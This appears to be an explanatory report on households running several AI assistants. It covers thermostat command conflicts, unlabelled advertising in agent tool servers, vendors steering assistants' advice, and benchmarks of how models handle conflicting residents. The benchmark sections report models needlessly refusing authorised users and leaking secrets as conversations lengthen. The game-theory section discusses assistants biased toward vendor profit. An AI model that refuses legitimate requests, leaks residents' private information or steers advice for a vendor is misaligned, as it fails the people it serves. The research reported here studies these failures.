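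A Google spokesperson called Sonos's claims misleading and said that interoperability was a priority, Screen Rant reported. During a court case between the companies, Wilson White, a senior policy director at Google, cited "some technical challenges" in having two assistants listen at the same time. He also said that Google had to balance interoperability with privacy and security, according to 9to5Google, which summarised a report by the news site Protocol. Sonos's chief legal officer, Eddie Lazarus, answered that Sonos already had the technology, and White said he would like to see a demonstration.

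In *Written Testimony of Wilson White*, White (2021) told a Senate subcommittee that Google already offered users choices, such as letting owners of many Android phones make Alexa their default assistant. That is a real choice, but it differs from the one Sonos wanted to offer, which was to call whichever assistant suits the question.

In 2023 the audio company Harman released three JBL speakers with both assistants available at once. Amazon and Google had worked together on the speakers, which used software to stop the assistants from talking over each other. The speakers show that White's technical concerns did not justify a permanent ban. The concerns may still have been real, since two more years of work and Google's cooperation may have resolved them.

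### Where the initiative stands now

The initiative's website still lists more than 80 supporting companies, but Amazon's *Voice Interoperability Initiative* still presents the 2023 JBL speakers as its main achievement. The future of those speakers is unclear. *5 Best Smart Speakers (2026)*, a buying guide that appears on a University of Georgia website, no longer recommends the JBL Authentics 200 because its reviewer couldn't confirm whether the speaker would get Amazon's or Google's newest assistant. In late 2024, a customer asked on Sonos's forum *why can we still only Use a single voice assistant*.

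Courts have done little to change this for speakers. One lawsuit, reported by Competition Policy International, accused Google of using its contracts to stop devices from responding to several wake words. In the US government's separate case over internet search, the judge barred Google from making its payments or software licences depend on a manufacturer's refusal to carry rival generative AI products. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) defines a device as a smartphone, tablet, laptop or desktop computer, so the ban covers Imran's tablet but not a smart speaker in the kitchen.

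Newer efforts aim to get assistants to work together. LF AI & Data's page *The Open Voice Interoperability Initiative* describes a separate project with a similar name, which published version 1.0 of its Open Floor Protocol in May 2025. The protocol lets one assistant hand an entire conversation to another, even one run by a different company. This would spare people from repeating themselves, but it gives up some of the privacy that Amazon's rule on transfers provided. The web standards body W3C also held a workshop on voice agents. In W3C's *Workshop Report* (2025), one speaker, RJ Burnham, argued that closed systems make it hard to move between vendors or combine their products. Participants reached no clear consensus on what to standardise first, according to PPC Land.

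### Two assistants, one thermostat

Vendors have cooperated more on appliances than on assistants. An industry alliance that includes Amazon, Apple and Google developed Matter, a common standard for lights, locks, thermostats and other smart home devices. Before Matter, a household often had to check whether a bulb worked with its platform, the vendor's system for controlling appliances. Matter also lets a household connect the same device to several platforms at once, a feature that Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, calls multi-fabric.

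Each platform can then control the device and see its current state. Helen can turn down the thermostat through the kitchen speaker, and Imran's display will show the new temperature. His vendor also learns about a change it had no part in, which adds to what it could infer about the family's day.

Problems arise when platforms send a device conflicting commands. Smartioleb, a seller of smart home products, says on a help page that the last command applies. That is weak evidence for how every Matter device behaves, but Sinopé describes the same approach for another wireless standard, Zigbee. In *The thermostat setpoint temperature is different from that programmed*, it tells owners of its thermostats that Zigbee has no order of priority and that devices carry out commands one after another.

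Suppose the family's thermostat controls an electric heat pump, and electricity costs 40 cents per kilowatt-hour from 5pm to 8pm. Helen has asked the kitchen speaker to save money at peak times. Imran has asked the display to keep the house comfortable for Margaret.

1. At 5.00 the kitchen speaker lowers the target from 21°C to 18°C.
2. At 5.15 the display finds the target too low and raises it to 21°C.
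3. At 5.30 the kitchen speaker checks again and lowers it to 18°C.
4. At 5.45 the display raises it again, and the cycle continues until 8.00.

If the heat pump uses 2 kilowatt-hours an hour at 21°C and 1.6 at 18°C, staying at 18°C all evening would save 48 cents. With the two assistants taking turns, the thermostat spends half the time at each setting, so the family saves about 24 cents and Margaret doesn't get a steady temperature. This ignores the time the house takes to cool and warm up.

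If the display checks every five minutes and the kitchen speaker still checks every half hour, the lower setting lasts only five minutes at a time, and the saving falls to 8 cents. The assistant that checks more often controls the setting most of the time, whatever the family would have preferred. If vendors want their own assistants to seem effective, they have a reason to make them check more often. Neither assistant has malfunctioned, and each one's history would show a series of successful commands.

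The family could fix this by agreeing to keep the temperature at 19°C or above while Margaret is at home and letting the kitchen speaker save money within that limit. But some device or service has to apply this rule to both assistants' commands, and allowing several platforms to control a thermostat doesn't establish which of them should do so.

According to Silicon Labs' *Matter 1.6 Spec*, thermostats have typically carried out platforms' commands without considering the user's wider preferences or recent actions. Matter 1.6, the newest version of the standard, makes some progress by adding Thermostat Suggestions, which should help a thermostat weigh a platform's proposal instead of just obeying the latest command. Someone would still have to supply the family's rule, and if Helen and Imran disagree about the temperature, the conflict is between residents as well as machines.

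### How people manage several vendors' controls

In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) studied how people cope with overlapping controls. They surveyed people recruited online who owned at least four smart devices, kept the 43 valid responses out of 60, and interviewed eight of the participants. Owners could use the switch on a device, its manufacturer's app, or a central system such as Alexa or Google Home that controls several brands.

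Few people settled on a single method for controlling their devices. Those with more devices used central systems more, but went back to a manufacturer's app when they needed a detailed setting or something broke. One participant could use voice to view a camera's picture but not to turn the camera. Another identified a particular bulb by a blinking light, a feature that the manufacturer's app had and Google's didn't. So even when devices from different vendors work together, households may depend on each manufacturer for some functions.

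Half of the interviewees were reluctant to buy a device that would take a lot of effort to fit into their existing system. One tried to avoid anything that needed a new app because "there is a cost of switching there". Another complained that manufacturers "assume you're Hue or IKEA exclusively". Some controls were also tied to a single account, so one man's wife couldn't change a routine he had set up in a manufacturer's app.

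In the survey, 65% of respondents had seen a smart device fail at least once, and 23% reported problems with misunderstood voice commands. Only 9% had returned a device after an error. One interviewee researched whether a heating problem came from the thermostat or from its connection to the central system. Finding the cause would be harder if two assistants were also sending conflicting commands.

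Zaidi and colleagues didn't design the study to estimate how common any of this is. Their participants were probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and the researchers interviewed only one person in each home. The interviews took place between September 2023 and March 2024, before assistants such as Alexa+ were available. The newer assistants' better language understanding may have reduced some of the frustration, but it wouldn't by itself allow a wife to edit her husband's routine.

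### Advertisements that arrive through a tool

Imran's tablet assistant earns nothing from advertising, but it can still pass advertisements on. When an AI agent needs information or a service that it doesn't have, it can call a tool run by another company. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The agent sends a request to the tool's server and adds the reply to its language model's input. If the reply contains an advertisement, the model can mention it in its answer or leave it out.

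*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common advertising was on tool servers in November 2026. The researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and were open to the public. They then sent test questions to tools that only look up information, and had language models check the suspicious results. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open servers (0.57%). Of these, 226 returned advertisements in the tests, and the rest only mentioned advertising in their descriptions. Among software packages that people can run on their own computers, the share was 0.04%.

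Advertising in public tools is therefore rare. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers couldn't test nearly 160,000 servers that required a login. The study also didn't measure how often people use each server, and one popular shopping tool could reach more households than many obscure ones. It didn't look specifically at the services behind Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, so it doesn't give a rate for home assistants.

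The advertisements that did appear were badly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 that the researchers examined had an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had no label, no advertiser's name, no reason for showing the advertisement, no disclosure of the commercial relationship, and no separation from ordinary results. About 65% of the links hid their destination, often behind an address belonging to the tool's operator.

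The tools adapted their advertisements to the question much more than they adapted their disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues compared pairs of replies by dividing the number of advertisements they shared by the total number of different advertisements in both. A score of 1 means the advertisements were the same, and 0 means the replies shared none. Repeating the same question produced an average score of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced the score by 0.42, and changing only whether the person wanted to buy something reduced it by 0.40. But a given tool disclosed no more to someone who was ready to buy.

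Most of the advertisements whose source the researchers could identify came from the tool's operator, usually as affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if someone buys. These links don't necessarily make the advice worse, because the tool might have suggested the same product anyway. The researchers found fewer sponsored items added by the operator (197, on nine servers), which can change which products the agent sees and in what order.

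Suppose Imran's tablet assistant recommends a powder because a shopping tool was paid to rank it first. The assistant's vendor earned nothing and may not have known about the payment. Even if the tool labelled the powder as sponsored, the assistant could have left the label out of its answer, although the study didn't test how often this happens. The tool's operator may also have received personal details, such as someone's location or preferences, because an agent writes its request from the conversation. If Imran realises the advice was bad, he'll probably blame the tablet assistant and perhaps replace it with another one that uses the same tool.

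Pouryousef and colleagues suggest attaching a standard advertising notice to each paid item. The app would show the notice regardless of what the model wrote. This would work better on Imran's tablet than on a speaker.

### Does competition keep vendors neutral?

A simple game shows when competition would protect the household. Two vendors have assistants in the same home. Each vendor can give neutral advice or steer, which here means biasing its assistant's answers towards whatever earns the vendor more. The numbers are invented and represent what each vendor earns from the household over some period.

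| | Vendor B is neutral | Vendor B steers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A is neutral | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 2, B earns 6 |
| Vendor A steers | A earns 6, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B stays neutral, A earns 6 by steering and 4 by staying neutral. If B steers, A earns 3 by steering and 2 by staying neutral. A therefore does better by steering whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both steer and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had stayed neutral. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Adding a competitor hasn't protected the household, because the household doesn't yet respond to what the vendors do.

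Now suppose that a household which notices steering leaves, and the vendor responsible then earns 0. Let *p* be the chance of being noticed. Against a neutral rival, a vendor that steers can expect to earn

6 × (1 − *p*)

which is more than the 4 it would earn by being neutral only if *p* is below one third. Against a rival that steers, it can expect 3 × (1 − *p*) instead of 2, and the threshold is again one third. (This leaves out any customers it might gain if the household catches its rival.) With a 20% chance of notice, steering beside a neutral rival is worth 4.8 and still pays. With a 50% chance, it is worth 3 and doesn't.

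Competition works quite well in this game once the household is reasonably likely to notice. Anyone arguing for relying on competition therefore needs evidence of how likely that is, and the number of assistants in the house isn't enough.

A vendor also has more reason to be honest if it expects to keep its customers for many years than if it is trying to improve this year's results. Suppose it can earn 6 a month by steering or 4 by staying neutral, the household has a 5% chance of noticing the steering each month, and the vendor earns nothing from the month of discovery onwards. Over a year, steering brings in about 52 on average and neutrality brings in 48, even though the household has a 46% chance of noticing by the end. Over two years, steering brings in about 81 on average and neutrality brings in 96.

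A scandal in one home could also make a large real vendor lose customers in thousands of others, which would make steering less attractive than it is in the game. But a vendor could limit its steering to products where people rarely compare answers.

### Noticing and leaving

Margaret could ask both assistants about washing powder and compare their answers. If they disagree, she learns that at least one answer may be wrong for her, but not which one or why. Even if they agree, the answer may be wrong for her, because the same manufacturer may have paid both vendors. Comparing answers helps most when the vendors have different interests, as Helen's retailer and Imran's subscription service do.

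People may not recognise steering even when they see it. Participants in the e-book experiment were poor at identifying the books that a chatbot had promoted. Their results don't give a value for *p*, because a household has months to spot a pattern. But a household also has many innocent explanations for what it sees. After years of misheard commands, Margaret could easily assume an odd recommendation was another mistake.

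In a shared home, it may also be unclear which assistant was responsible. Amazon's *Showcasing the benefits of multi-assistant experiences* (2023) reports that during trials of the JBL speakers, some people couldn't always remember which assistant they had used, and others had to ask another member of the household. Amazon and Google solved the immediate problem by letting either assistant stop the other's timers and music, which is convenient but gives people less reason to keep track of which one they used. If Leila's toy, Margaret's powder and Helen's batteries came from different assistants, no one person may have seen enough purchases to notice that one vendor's suggestions were always expensive.

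A household that notices steering may not leave. If it leaves with probability *s* and otherwise goes on as before, the threshold applies to *p* × *s*. If half of the households that notice leave, steering stays profitable until the chance of noticing reaches two thirds. If fewer than a third leave, steering is profitable even when every household notices.

If Helen replaced the retailer's assistant, the family might need to rebuild its routines, teach the new system everyone's voices and tastes, and learn new commands. Matter makes part of the switch easier because a compatible thermostat or light can move to the new platform, but it doesn't transfer the notes and shopping history that made the old assistant useful. Margaret uses the kitchen speaker most, but she doesn't hold the account.

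The CHI survey gives a rough idea of how rarely people give up on a device. Around two thirds had experienced a failure, but only 9%, or about four people, had returned a device because of one. Many failures were presumably easy to fix, so this doesn't show that people who kept their devices felt trapped. Still, a broken device is much easier to notice than a biased recommendation.

Having several assistants makes it easier to stop using one of them for a particular task. Margaret can stop asking the kitchen speaker about shopping and keep using it for timers, without persuading Helen to replace anything. The retailer would then lose the purchases it hoped to win by steering her. This can discipline the retailer only if someone in the house learns which assistant gives better advice about washing powder, which an independent tester could find out for thousands of households at once.

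## Whose instruction wins when residents disagree

An independent tester could tell Margaret which assistant gives better advice about washing powder, but not whether she or Helen should decide how warm the house is. A limit that everyone accepted would have stopped the two assistants' conflict over the family's thermostat. If a single assistant controls the heating and the family hasn't agreed on anything, the assistant still has to set a temperature, so it needs a rule for choosing between residents.

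### Five possible rules

The most obvious rule is to obey the account holder. It suits decisions where a mistake is expensive or dangerous and one person will be held responsible. If Helen has told the assistant to lock the front door every night and Adam asks it to leave the door open for a friend, most families would want Helen's instruction to stand. But an account only shows who set a device up. Suppose Helen limits the heating to 18°C and then goes away for three days. Margaret is at home all day and can't warm the house, even though the heating now affects Helen only through the bill. The house also has two account holders, so the rule doesn't settle disagreements between Helen and Imran about things both their accounts control.

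An assistant can instead obey whoever is speaking. This works well for timers, music and lights, because nobody has to register or prove who they are. It causes problems when one person's request undoes something another relies on. For example, Margaret's daily reminder to take her tablets goes off during Adam's film, and he tells the assistant to cancel it. Because he is the one speaking, the assistant cancels the daily reminder permanently.

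Obeying the speaker also fails when the assistant is acting for someone who isn't in the room. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on conversations in which the model represented one person while talking to another. In one conversation, the model had to sell a used car without revealing the lowest price the seller would take. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented. Better instructions and extra training could reduce leaks or needless refusals, but reducing one increased the other. At home, both people may be residents. If Imran asks the assistant to keep a birthday trip secret and Helen asks what he has booked, loyalty to "the user" doesn't settle what it should tell her.

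Giving the decision to the person most affected protects people from a majority that wants to control their bodies or bedrooms. Margaret should choose the temperature of her own room, whoever holds the account. In the shared parts of the house, several people can claim to be the most affected, and the assistant has to judge between them. Bedtime is harder still, because Leila is the person most affected when the lights go out at half past seven, and the rule would let her keep them on.

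A vote works well for choices where everybody shares the result, such as a film. But it ignores how much each person cares. If only Margaret likes radio plays, she will lose every evening, even if the others barely mind what is on. A vote can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose Helen's order of preference is comedy, thriller, western; Imran's is thriller, western, comedy; and Adam's is western, comedy, thriller. Two people prefer the comedy to the thriller, two prefer the thriller to the western, and two prefer the western to the comedy.

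Adding up everyone's interests takes strength of feeling into account. If Adam has an online exam and Margaret would mildly like the radio on, Adam gets a quiet hour. But small gains for several people can outweigh serious harm to one. Suppose Helen, Imran, Leila and Margaret would each get 2 points of amusement from hearing Adam's messages read aloud, and Adam would lose 7. The total is a gain of 1 point, so the assistant would read them out. A family could accept this rule only if it had limits that no total could override.

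### The rule as a formula

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, wrote the last rule, including its limits, as a single problem:

choose the action a that maximises Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), provided that a is in F(Cₛ, Π)

Σ means that the assistant adds up one term for each resident, and i is the resident's number in the list.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
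| a | an action the assistant could take | setting the thermostat to 20°C |
| Uᵢ | how good the action is for resident i, including its effect on their privacy | Margaret's score for 20°C |
| Cᵢ | private information about resident i | Margaret's aching joints, which she hasn't mentioned to Imran |
| pᵢ | resident i's authority | Helen's right to control her own payment card |
| wᵢ | the weight on resident i's interests, which is zero or more | 1 for everybody, if all count equally |
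| Cₛ | information that the residents share | the family calendar |
| Π | the policy on who can overrule whom and who may learn what | only Adam may hear Adam's messages |
| F | the set of actions that the policy allows | changing the temperature, but not reading out the messages |

The assistant rules out every action that breaks the policy before it compares totals, so the family's amusement at Adam's messages is never counted. Two of the simpler rules are special cases. Obeying the account holder means giving Helen a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while obeying the speaker means giving the weight of 1 to whoever spoke last instead.

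Yang and colleagues treat the weights as inputs to the formula. In a home, the vendor, the account holder or the residents together could set them. A vendor knows little about the family and could quietly add a term for its own interests, as the flight-booking models described earlier in effect did when they put a sponsor's interests beside the customer's. An account holder has an obvious reason to give herself a high weight. Residents who decide together are better placed than either, although someone who depends on the others for a home, as Margaret may, could agree to a lower weight than she would like. Equal weights are a reasonable default for shared rooms, and any change should need the agreement of the people who would lose by it.

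Even then, the model may favour some values over others by default. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 artificial household scenes, asking what a robot should do next. Each scene came with several reasonable actions that served different values. The models tended to choose actions that favoured safety or fitted in with people's routines over those that protected privacy. When they were told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, they chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. So a family could give privacy a high weight in the settings and still not get it. Picking from a written list is a simplified test, but a model that can't follow the family's priorities there is unlikely to do better in a real home.

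### Three temperatures, three answers

Suppose the thermostat is on Helen's account and the family is choosing between 18, 20 and 23°C for the evening. Helen wants to save money, while Imran and Margaret want to be warm. Each temperature has a score from 0 to 10 for each person.

| Temperature | Helen | Imran | Margaret | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
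| 20°C | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| 23°C | 0 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 0 |

If the assistant obeys Helen, it chooses 18°C. If it adds up the scores with equal weights, it chooses 23°C. A vote would also choose 23°C, since Imran and Margaret both like that best. If the assistant tries to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, it chooses 20°C, the only temperature that leaves nobody with a score of 0.

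The case for 20°C looks strong here because it lowers the total by only one point and spares Helen an evening she would score at 0. But protecting the worst-off resident can lower the total by more. If Helen scored 23°C at 4, the total at that temperature would be 23 points, five more than at 20°C. The assistant would still choose 20°C, and Imran and Margaret would lose seven points between them to raise the lowest score from 4 to 5.

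The sum is also sensitive to the residents' weights. If Helen's weight rises above about 1.17 while the others stay at 1, the answer changes from 23 to 20°C, and if it rises above 3, to 18°C. A small adjustment in a settings menu could therefore decide how warm the house is all winter, and Margaret might never know that anyone had made it.

Families make this choice every day, so they could also take turns. Alternating between 18 and 23°C would give Helen and Imran an average of 5 and Margaret 4.5. Helen and Margaret would both prefer 20°C every evening, and Imran would do no worse. Alternating between 20 and 23°C would give Helen an average of 3, Imran 7.5 and Margaret 8, which is a possible compromise if Helen can put up with it.

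### Comparing people, and people who exaggerate

All of this assumes that a 10 from Helen means as much as a 10 from Imran. Helen is thinking about a bill and Margaret about her joints, and no instrument measures both on one scale. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) handles this in one of its models by assuming that everyone's scores add up to the same total. That hardly changes this family's scores, which already add up to 16, 15 and 16, and 23°C still comes out ahead. In other cases, the assumption would give someone who barely notices the temperature as much influence as someone the cold makes ill.

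Residents may also lie. If Helen knows that the assistant adds up the scores, she can claim that 20°C is worth 10 to her instead of 6. The total for 20°C rises to 22, so the assistant chooses it, and Helen gets a temperature she values at 6 instead of one she values at 0. Imran can reply by scoring 20°C at 0, which lowers its total to 17 and returns the assistant to 23°C. The assistant then no longer has reliable information about what anyone wants. Protecting the worst-off doesn't prevent lying either. If Imran claims that 20°C is as bad for him as 18°C, every temperature has a lowest score of 0 and the rule can't choose between them.

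Fickinger and colleagues showed that this problem is very general. They studied an AI system that learns what several people want by watching what they do, and then acts for all of them. They applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about rules under which nobody ever gains by misrepresenting their wishes. Unless a rule uses chance or people have a lot to lose from pretending, it can meet that standard only by letting a single person choose or by allowing just two possible outcomes.

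This gives the account holder's rule an advantage. If Helen always decides, nobody has a reason to exaggerate, because nobody else's answer counts. A majority vote between two options has the same advantage, but it gives power to whoever picks the options. This family chooses 20°C over 18°C, but 23°C over 20°C. An assistant that asks "Warmer or cooler?" therefore needs watching for the same reason as one that asks leading questions about headphones.

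Choices that lie along a line are an exception. If everybody has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it, the assistant can sort the favourites and pick the middle one. Here they are 18, 23 and 23°C, so it picks 23. Helen gains nothing by naming 10°C, and Imran gains nothing by naming 30, because the middle value would still be 23. The method works for heating, volume and brightness, but not for films. It also ignores strength of feeling, which leaves Helen with a score of 0.

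A follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), offered a partial cure, which is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person. The assistant could note where Helen sets the thermostat when she is home alone, instead of asking her to score temperatures. To make it believe that she loves the cold, she would have to sit in it. Each person then tries to maximise

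β × (value of their own action to them) + (expected value to them of what the assistant does later)

where β is how much the first part matters compared with the second. When β is large enough, honesty is always the best policy. Smaller values help too. In a vote between three options with three voters, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that dishonest voting can pay across a third of the possible preferences when β is 0, but only a ninth when it is 1. The drawback at home is that what people do alone isn't always what they want. Margaret may keep the heating low because she worries about Helen's bill, and the assistant would learn that she likes 18°C.

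Asking for reasons instead of scores avoids some of these problems. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), each user marks an option as wanted, unwanted or neither. If some people want it and nobody objects, there is no conflict. Otherwise the robot weighs the users' arguments for and against each option. Those arguments can reveal compromises that scores wouldn't show. If Helen objects to 23°C because electricity is expensive until eight o'clock, the family could keep the house at 20°C until then and warm it up afterwards. But someone still has to decide how much each argument counts, and people can invent reasons as easily as scores.

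### Can current models follow a rule?

Choosing a rule would achieve little if assistants couldn't apply it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on a set of simulated office problems called Muses-Bench. They fixed the right priorities in advance, so the tests measure whether a model follows a given rule and not whether the rule is fair. There were three tasks:

1. Several colleagues give instructions at once, and the model has to decide which to carry out and then do so correctly. Each person has an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might stop a project while an engineer asks to continue it.
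2. The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer people on the authorised list and refuse the rest, including some who pressure it or falsely claim to have permission.
3. The model arranges a meeting for people who are free at different times, some of whom reveal this only when it asks them.

In the first task, nearly all the models made more mistakes when people's instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when they were compatible and 86.8% when they weren't. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

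Conflict may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues reran the conflict cases on four models, giving them only the most senior people's requests, one at a time. Two models improved, by 6 and 11 points. GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, which suggests that some of these cases contained harder instructions to begin with.

The second task showed that a model can protect privacy by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping information from unauthorised people, but only 60.4 for helping those who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1 on the same measures, while GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. A family would quickly notice if the assistant refused to tell Helen about her own appointments. A leak is easier to miss because the person whose secret is revealed may not be in the room.

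Privacy also got worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 in only five rounds. Most of the decline came in the first six rounds. Some models did not decline, including GPT-5.2, which leaked nothing but failed authorised users in more than half of the episodes. The decline is worrying for a home because assistants such as Alexa+ can keep a conversation going for days, which gives a teenager plenty of time to keep asking what his parents are planning.

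Yang and colleagues also tested whether leaks were more likely with other people present, by repeating the second task with only one person talking to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by about 7 points over the conversation when only the person seeking the information took part, and by about 20 when others did too. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, leaking in 32% of episodes with that person alone and in none when legitimate users were also present. A vendor that tests its assistant with one person at a time could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of leaks when several people use it.

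The third task was the hardest, and even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in about a fifth of cases. When one organiser spoke for everybody, with the same people and timetable, the success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 points. So the models could often solve the scheduling problem itself, and much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of what each person had told them, which an assistant also has to do when arranging a family dinner.

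### What carries over from offices to families

Authority in a family depends on the subject, not on a rank from 1 to 10. Helen can decide what goes on her card, Margaret can decide what happens in her bedroom, and Imran and Helen can decide together when Leila goes to bed. Yang and colleagues warn that their fixed hierarchy is "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that real authority should come from things like ownership, delegation and consent, under rules people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest a decision.

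The second task is closer to home life than the first because its list of authorised people depends on the information requested, not on seniority. A household could write a similar list, which might let the cardholder approve purchases, let the occupant control a bedroom, and keep shared rooms within an agreed range of temperatures. Anyone might be allowed to set a timer, but only the person who set a medicine reminder could cancel it. Such a list applies each of the five rules where it works best. It would settle most everyday conflicts before the assistant had to weigh anybody's happiness, but it would need revising as Adam gets older and wouldn't resolve a real disagreement between Helen and Imran about the shared rooms.

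Writing the list down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In one version of the first task, Yang and colleagues added a register of each person's identity and authority and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other models showed no clear change. For money and private information, ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions would be safer than an instruction to the model.

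Models may also guess for themselves who is in charge. When researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore the titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by nearly 7 points, while the other three models tested did about as well as before. The experiment didn't test family roles, but a vendor should still check whether its assistant gives more weight to someone it takes for the father, whatever the household has told it.

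*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It put models in charge of a robot in simulated homes, with 750 scored episodes covering six separate weeks of household life. In one example, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, and the robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at it or lies when she asks. The study tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the strongest now available. Every frontier model had its lowest success rate in the week about dealing with several people, and had particular trouble reconciling competing requests.

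Kim and colleagues created that week because early tests had suggested that models handled such situations poorly, so a low score there isn't surprising. They also designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which real family arguments often lack. Even so, the result shows that the office findings remain relevant, because newer models are still weak at the part of the job that matters most in a shared home.

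### Knowing who is speaking

Every rule except obeying whoever is speaking requires the assistant to know who that is. Otherwise it can't apply Helen's authority to Helen's request, count one vote per person, or tell whether Margaret is cancelling her own reminder. Muses-Bench labelled each message with the sender's name. A smart speaker in a kitchen has to identify people by voice, possibly over the noise of a running tap.

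The same is true of ordinary commands. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PEC-Home*, studied how people shorten their requests as they get used to an assistant. Someone might start by asking for the bedroom air conditioner to run at 26 degrees from ten o'clock, and later just ask the assistant to take care of the air conditioner for the night. In a house with three people, each can mean a different temperature by "comfortable". When GPT-4o could look up earlier conversations, it carried out 93% of the complete commands correctly but only 56% of the shortest ones. Without those conversations, it carried out about 1% of the shortest correctly. The conversations were artificial and the models are now old, so current assistants may do better, but even a better model can't look up the right person's habits if it mistakes one resident for another.

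If an assistant identifies the speaker correctly 95% of the time and the family makes 40 requests a day, it will attribute about two of them to the wrong person every day. These errors matter little when someone asks for music, but they are serious for purchases and private messages, so for those the assistant should ask for a code or send a confirmation to the right person's phone. When it isn't sure who is talking, it can allow only what anyone in the house may do. That is safe but inconvenient, and it would mostly affect people whose voices the system recognises badly. People who have never registered a voice, such as Dorota, would face these limits every time.

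### Two prototypes

Two research teams have built assistants for several people. In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) borrowed their method from research on resolving human conflicts. The system collects everyone's preferences and schedules, proposes a plan and explains which conflicts it found, then revises the plan when people object. One language model does the planning while two others look up the relevant preferences, so no single model has to both find the information and weigh it.

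Lee and colleagues compared MAP with a single GPT-4 assistant in an office, a care home and a shared house. Each case involved three people, 60 rules about their preferences and schedules, and 12 conflicts. The single assistant found only about half of the rules in some tests, and in its worst scenario it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. One typical mistake in the shared house was missing that one person's maximum temperature was lower than the temperature another had requested. MAP did significantly better in all three settings.

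In the comparison, MAP mainly proved better at noticing that people wanted different things, which has to happen before a household can apply any rule for settling conflicts. The comparison doesn't show that MAP is fair, because a researcher who had designed the scenarios also wrote the correct answers, and the scenarios came with their own ways of settling conflicts. In the care home, the robot gave priority to residents in alphabetical order, and in the shared house, the housemates were to discuss their disagreements.

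Twelve people also tried MAP for about an hour each. Ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, partly because they disliked doing it themselves. Seven found that MAP overlooked rules, wrongly identified conflicts or made inconsistent decisions. One found that the system sometimes favoured their preferences and sometimes a roommate's, and complained that "this unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around". All twelve were making plans for imaginary people and nobody had to live with MAP's decisions, so the study can't show whether residents would accept a decision that went against them.

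For *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) interviewed family members about their problems with assistants at home. They then built an app, run by a small language model, that tries to balance the needs of children, older people, neurodivergent people and other adults. To recognise its users, the app records five short clips of each person's voice, stores measurements from them on the device and deletes the recordings. They report that this worked even when several people were talking, but none of the eight scores in their automated evaluation measures how often the app mistakes one person for another.

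Thirty-six people from three families tested the app and gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5. In one trial, four members of a family made conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted to play, one adult wanted to celebrate, another needed some quiet, and an older relative wanted everything switched off. The app gave each a considerate answer, and Chandra and Navneet concluded that it had avoided a conflict. But these answers don't settle whether the music goes off, which is what the older relative would care about.

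The measured results are hard to rely on. In the paper's summary, the app's fairness score is 90%, compared with 85% for a system made of several models, but in the introduction the scores are 82% and 61%. The safety violation rates also differ, at 0% compared with 7% in one place and 1.5% compared with 4.2% in the other. Chandra and Navneet acknowledge that most of their test data was artificial, their automatic scoring was generous when the main judge failed, and their sample was small and narrow. The study is reasonable evidence that some families liked the app, but weak evidence that it treated their members fairly.

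In the interviews, one man said that when everyone asked at once, the assistant always answered his wife first. An older participant didn't know why it had helped a grandson with a game before dealing with a medication reminder. A child complained that it listened only to Dad when the family was planning a film night. These people had noticed a pattern but couldn't tell whether the assistant was following a rule, recognising some voices better than others or answering the loudest person. The man suggested a log showing whom it helps first. In Helen and Imran's house, a similar log could show Margaret how often the assistant had refused her requests for heat, if she could read it without asking the account holder.

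## The account holder's power over other residents

Margaret would have to ask Helen for such a log, because Helen holds the kitchen speaker's account. Helen would probably say yes, and they may never argue about it.

Helen's control of the account continues after a disagreement about the heating is settled. Of the two, only Helen can play back the other's requests. Even if she never does, Margaret may not ask the speaker about a symptom that worries her if she thinks her daughter might see the question, and Helen won't know that she held back.

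### How one resident ends up in control

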